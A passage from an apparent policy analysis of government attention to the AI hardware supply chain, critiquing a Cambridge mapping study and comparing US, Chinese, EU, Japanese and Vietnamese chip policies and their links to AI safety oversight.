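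| Facilitate | Eases permits, visas or grid connections | Britain's AI Growth Zones |

A supply-chain review normally counts as monitoring. If the law compels companies to answer, as it did for the 2023 US assessment, the review also imposes a requirement.

### What governments mention and leave out

Four of the 137 elements account for about a third of all references: public subsidy and state investment, standards and governance bodies, rules on where data is hosted, and specialised or national datasets. About 46 elements do not appear in any of the documents.

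Most of the missing elements belong to what the researchers call the "physical middle" of the chain, which includes parts of chip design, packaging and testing, the manufacture of AI servers, and accelerators sold on the open market. Chip design software hardly appears either, even though three companies dominate it.

The UK takes part in 41 of the 137 elements of the AI supply chain, but its AI policies name only three, according to Europa Press. *Третину глобального ланцюга постачань AI уряди не помічають у політиці та регулюванні*, an account of the study in the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение, lists Arm's chip designs and Linde's industrial gases among the omissions. The gap is wider for Japan, whose AI policies also name just three elements. Its 101 companies in the chain cover 69, second only to the United States.

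The researchers have built tools that governments can use to audit their own positions and decide when to find a second supplier or replace a foreign one. Liu argues that many governments don't know their own strengths and weaknesses, and must learn them before they can bargain credibly over how to govern AI.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The British figure of three is hard to reconcile with the AI Hardware Plan of June 2026, which covers AI processors, optical links, sensors and power electronics. Most likely, the researchers did not read the plan. They had fewer than three documents per government on average, so they can't have included every chip strategy, subsidy law and export rule. The figure therefore shows how little hardware features in Britain's main AI policies, but not that British policy as a whole ignores it.

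A government can leave chipmaking materials and equipment out of its AI strategy and still pay close attention to them, as Japan does. A state-backed Japanese fund bought the photoresist maker JSR, and Japan licenses exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. Japanese officials may have written about these industries in trade or industrial policy, where an AI researcher would be less likely to look.

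The number of mentions is also a poor measure of attention, because one vague sentence can include as many elements as a law with billions in funding. The six modes help to distinguish such sentences from funded laws. Public subsidy is, unsurprisingly, among the most frequently named elements, since almost any national strategy mentions funding.

The finding that a third of the chain goes unmentioned also depends on how finely the researchers divided it. If governments mention six of the ten elements in a layer, 40 per cent of its elements are missing, but the layer as a whole still counts as mentioned. A policy that simply promises to support "semiconductors" raises the same problem, because the word could cover one element or thirty.

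In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, Brackett (2026) warns that defining the AI supply chain too broadly makes it harder to set priorities, while a narrow definition misses risks. She finds that the US government has no agreed definition and recommends that it state which components each of its programmes covers.

A count of positions gives every element equal weight, so ASML's monopoly on EUV machines counts the same for the Netherlands as a minor role in a crowded market would. Britain's 41 positions therefore don't make it more powerful than a country with ten. To compare their leverage, a reviewer would also need to know how long customers would take to replace each supplier.

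A country's position in the supply chain doesn't give its government control, as Liu and Turobov stress. Linde, for example, is legally an Irish company, has its main offices in England, and was formed in 2018 from a German firm and an American one. British ministers could not easily use its gas plants around the world to put pressure on anyone.

A factory or data centre may be controlled from abroad even when it is on home soil. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to* describes evidence that foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the large computing sites in Britain. They run the machines through a "control plane", the software that starts jobs and controls who can log in. If a company or its government withdrew access, the servers could be made unusable remotely. A review should therefore record who operates each data centre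 as well as where it is.

### Five approaches

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that the United States, China, the EU and the "middle powers" share the same main objectives for AI, including innovation, national security and protection from harm. They differ in which objectives they put first. The table compares five governments on hardware, using the three aims of a supply-chain review and the six Cambridge modes. The ratings are judgements based on the laws, budgets and plans described below.

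| | Main aim | Main modes | Link between chip reviews and AI safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leverage | Restrict, fund | Informal at most |
| China | Security of supply | Fund, require | None in public |
| European Union | Security of supply | Fund, monitor | None, but safety law uses training compute |
| Japan | Security of supply, then leverage | Fund, restrict | None in public |
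| Vietnam | Industrial growth | Facilitate, fund | None in public |

#### The United States

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security goal, as CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* notes. The plan calls for more domestic chipmaking and tighter enforcement of export controls. It also proposes that American companies sell allies complete packages of chips, cloud services and models.

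Those sales are a form of leverage too, because a customer that builds its AI on American products will find it hard to switch to others. Many governments buy these products in the name of "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national control. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) summarises a Stanford University report on what NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI offer these governments. They get more say over where the machines are and whose law applies, but they still depend on American technology.

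Most US semiconductor funding goes to security of supply. The CHIPS and Science Act set aside $39 billion in grants for factories, and companies can also claim a tax credit, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether chip imports threaten national security. The investigation led to a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips in January 2026.

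Brackett thinks American policy has focused too much on the most advanced GPUs. Her example of a neglected product is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that customers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. Weapons, telephone networks and some AI systems use FPGAs. Manufacturers make them on older processes, in which China has built a lot of capacity.

The State Department launched Pax Silica, the partnership behind the San Francisco Declaration, in December 2025 to coordinate supplies of everything from minerals to data centres. India joined in February 2026. The Gulf members contribute money and energy. The partnership could make its members' supplies more secure, and it also gives Washington a way to draw them into its China policy.

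Pax Silica would be a natural place to discuss a shared register of accelerators, since its members already want to know where sensitive technology goes. But none of the five working groups the State Department proposed in November deals specifically with AI safety.

It is also unclear how firmly the United States will use its leverage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over chip controls and enforcing them strictly, and forecasts something in between. The debate now depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If whoever has the most compute can improve their models fastest, each concession on chips gives up a larger advantage than it used to.

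The Commerce Department handles both chip controls and AI testing, so the officials who license accelerators and those at CAISI who measure how capable Chinese models are could easily share what they know. However, American developers have no general duty to prove that a model is safe before they train it on a large cluster. Marketplace's *Circular spaghetti* (2026) reported in October that President Trump had signed an agreement with AI executives under which the industry would police itself. David Widder, who studies the AI supply chain, doubted that this would work because the companies have mixed incentives.

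#### China

China's main aim is to avoid being cut off from foreign hardware. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, organises AI policy around building domestic capacity for infrastructure and other resources, according to *China's AI Policies*. In setting priorities for the plan in October 2025, Communist Party leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies.

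China's national chip fund provides much of the money for its chip industry, and local governments and state banks add more. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), which is more than the US CHIPS Act provides in grants for factories. The comparison is only rough, because the fund buys shares in companies and may get its money back.

Beijing also creates customers for Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in late 2025 that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and had told chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms. This gives Chinese equipment makers practice, but in the meantime chipmakers may produce worse or more expensive chips.

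These policies are steadily pushing foreign suppliers out of China, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. But China still needs foreign markets for its products and, at some unexpected points in the supply chain, foreign processing. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, points out that China is the largest source of raw silicon, yet Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of the silicon it uses. A review that covered only mining would miss this dependence.

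Leverage is the second priority of Chinese policy. China pursues it mainly through the mineral controls, which have their legal basis in the 2020 Export Control Law. It oversees AI separately. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and security, and many must register their models with the internet regulator. The government could combine this register with its knowledge of domestic chip production and state-funded data centres, but it has not said publicly that it does.

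#### The European Union

The EU relies heavily on imported accelerators, so its chip policy is mostly about security of supply and industrial growth. The Chips Act of 2023 set a target of 20 per cent of world chip production by 2030 and was intended to attract €43 billion of public and private investment. It allows member states to subsidise factories that are the first of their kind in Europe.

The EU's target of a 20 per cent share of the global microchip market by 2030 was very unrealistic. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, cited a Commission forecast of only 11.7 per cent by that date. The Commission controlled only about 5 per cent of the expected funding, and most of the rest was to come from national governments and companies. Germany had hoped for two large Intel fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them in 2025.

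The European Parliament and the member states must approve Chips Act 2.0, the Commission's proposed replacement for the Chips Act. Better monitoring would help the EU anticipate a shortage, but it would not replace lost supplies from Taiwan. A single member state, the Netherlands, also decides on most export licences for ASML, the EU's most important strength.

European purchasing rules may have a faster effect than new fabs. The Commission has a framework for judging how much a cloud service depends on foreign suppliers. Its criteria include where the chips and software come from, according to ABI Research's *EU & U.K. AI Sovereignty Strengthens*. A provider that wants public contracts therefore has to trace part of its supply chain. Yet the EU also plans to support up to five AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and for now it would have to import nearly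 all of them.

Of the five, the EU comes closest to using compute in safety law. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. Ten thousand Rubin GPUs running at their peak rate would pass that threshold in about eight hours.

The Commission learns about a training run from the developer. Its chip monitoring is designed to warn of shortages and does not check the figure a developer reports against the number of accelerators the developer bought. Officials could make that comparison without new factories or export controls, but they would need data on accelerator sales by customer, which the companies regard as highly confidential.

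#### Japan

Japan supplies products that every advanced fab needs, so it has a position in the supply chain to protect as well as supply risks of its own. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government designate critical products, ask companies about their supply chains and subsidise production. Chips were among the first products on the list, and the government has since added the equipment and materials for making them.

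In November 2024 Japan's government promised more than 10 trillion yen, about $65 billion at the time, for chips and AI by 2030. Some of the money supports existing strengths, and some goes to fabrication, where Japan fell behind decades ago. The government helped pay for a TSMC plant in Kumamoto that makes older kinds of chips. It is also paying for Rapidus, a new company that hopes to mass-produce "2 nm" chips in Hokkaido from 2027. By 2025 Rapidus had never made a commercial chip, and the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen to it.

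Rapidus is a big gamble. It has IBM's help with the process and can buy EUV machines, but it lacks TSMC's years of practice in raising yields. If it succeeds, Japan will have a modest alternative to Taiwan. The government might have gained Japan more leverage by spending the same money on film, resists and equipment, where Japanese companies already lead.

Japan has tested that leverage once, in July 2019, when a political dispute with South Korea led it to tighten controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to that country. Liu treats the case as a warning, because South Korea responded by building up its own producers. According to trade figures, the response worked much better for some chemicals than others. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from roughly 42 per cent in 2018 to 8 per cent in 2022, while its share of photoresist imports fell only from about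 93 to 77 per cent.

The difference fits what suppliers say about the two products. Purifying hydrogen fluoride is difficult, but a chemical company can learn it fairly quickly, and buyers had a strong reason to help. Resists are much harder to replace, and Japanese firms had decades of experience making them. Japan eased the controls on some shipments within weeks and removed them in 2023, so South Korean fabs never faced a long cut-off of either product.

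Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency hosts the country's AI Safety Institute, and the government has also used the agency to invest in the chipmaker Rapidus. So far the two roles appear to be separate. The institute publishes guidance on testing AI systems, and Japan's 2025 AI law relies mainly on cooperation and sets no penalties for developers. Still, if officials wanted to ask Rapidus to report its accelerator customers, they would already have an agency to contact.

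#### Vietnam

Vietnam has hardly any chip companies of its own, but foreign firms such as Intel and Amkor assemble and test chips there. Its September 2024 strategy aims for at least 100 chip design companies, ten packaging and testing plants and one small fab by 2030, and also calls for 50,000 engineers. The military-owned company Viettel began building the fab in January 2026.

According to Liu, Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years, an increase of about 23 per cent a year. The 8 per cent figure closely resembles a forecast that the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group published in 2024, so it may be as much a prediction about foreign investment as a government target.

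None of the three aims dominates Vietnam's policy, which is mainly about jobs, skills and investment. The government offers tax breaks and easier procedures, and a fund set up at the end of 2024 can pay up to half the initial cost of some chip and AI research centres. More packaging plants would give Vietnam some leverage, since closing them would interrupt deliveries within weeks. But if Vietnam used that leverage, the foreign owners could move future investment to Malaysia or the Philippines, and Vietnam would lose the industry it is trying to build.

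Packaging also does little to secure Vietnam's own chip supply. The plants send finished chips to whichever customer ordered them, and a Vietnamese data centre has to buy accelerators like any other buyer. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, classifies AI systems by risk and doesn't address chip supply. If Vietnam's plants began to package advanced accelerators, however, the country could contribute the plants' records to an international chip count.

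### Building separately or together

Each of these strategies makes some sense for the country that wrote it, but together they are changing the supply chain. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, describes how the chain is dividing into one system led by the United States and another led by China, and how governments are bringing production closer to home.

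Both trends make oversight harder, because counting accelerators would require more governments to cooperate. If Japan, Europe and China each had a leading-edge foundry, the number of governments involved would roughly double from today's three, and any one of them could hide some of its output. Europe is still some way from having such a foundry, as it has no company close to TSMC's level.

The Cambridge researchers think no country can be completely self-sufficient in AI. Liu proposes small coalitions in which each country contributes what it does best and none can dominate the others. Liu's example is optical chips, which carry data between processors as light. Soitec in France supplies the base material, Tower Semiconductor in Israel supplies the wafers, and Lumentum in the United States and Sivers in Sweden supply the lasers.

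Such a coalition spreads leverage more evenly, but it can be fragile. Suppose a product has three stages, each with one supplier, and each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of a serious stoppage in a given year. The chance that production continues all year is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. With a second, independent supplier at every stage, and either able to meet all the demand, that chance rises to more than 99 per cent.

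A coalition needs some duplication among its members, and someone has to pay for the spare capacity. This duplication would weaken oversight less than five separate national supply chains would, if the members agreed to share their production and sales records. Governments could write that condition into subsidy contracts for new plants, because companies have the most reason to accept it at that stage.
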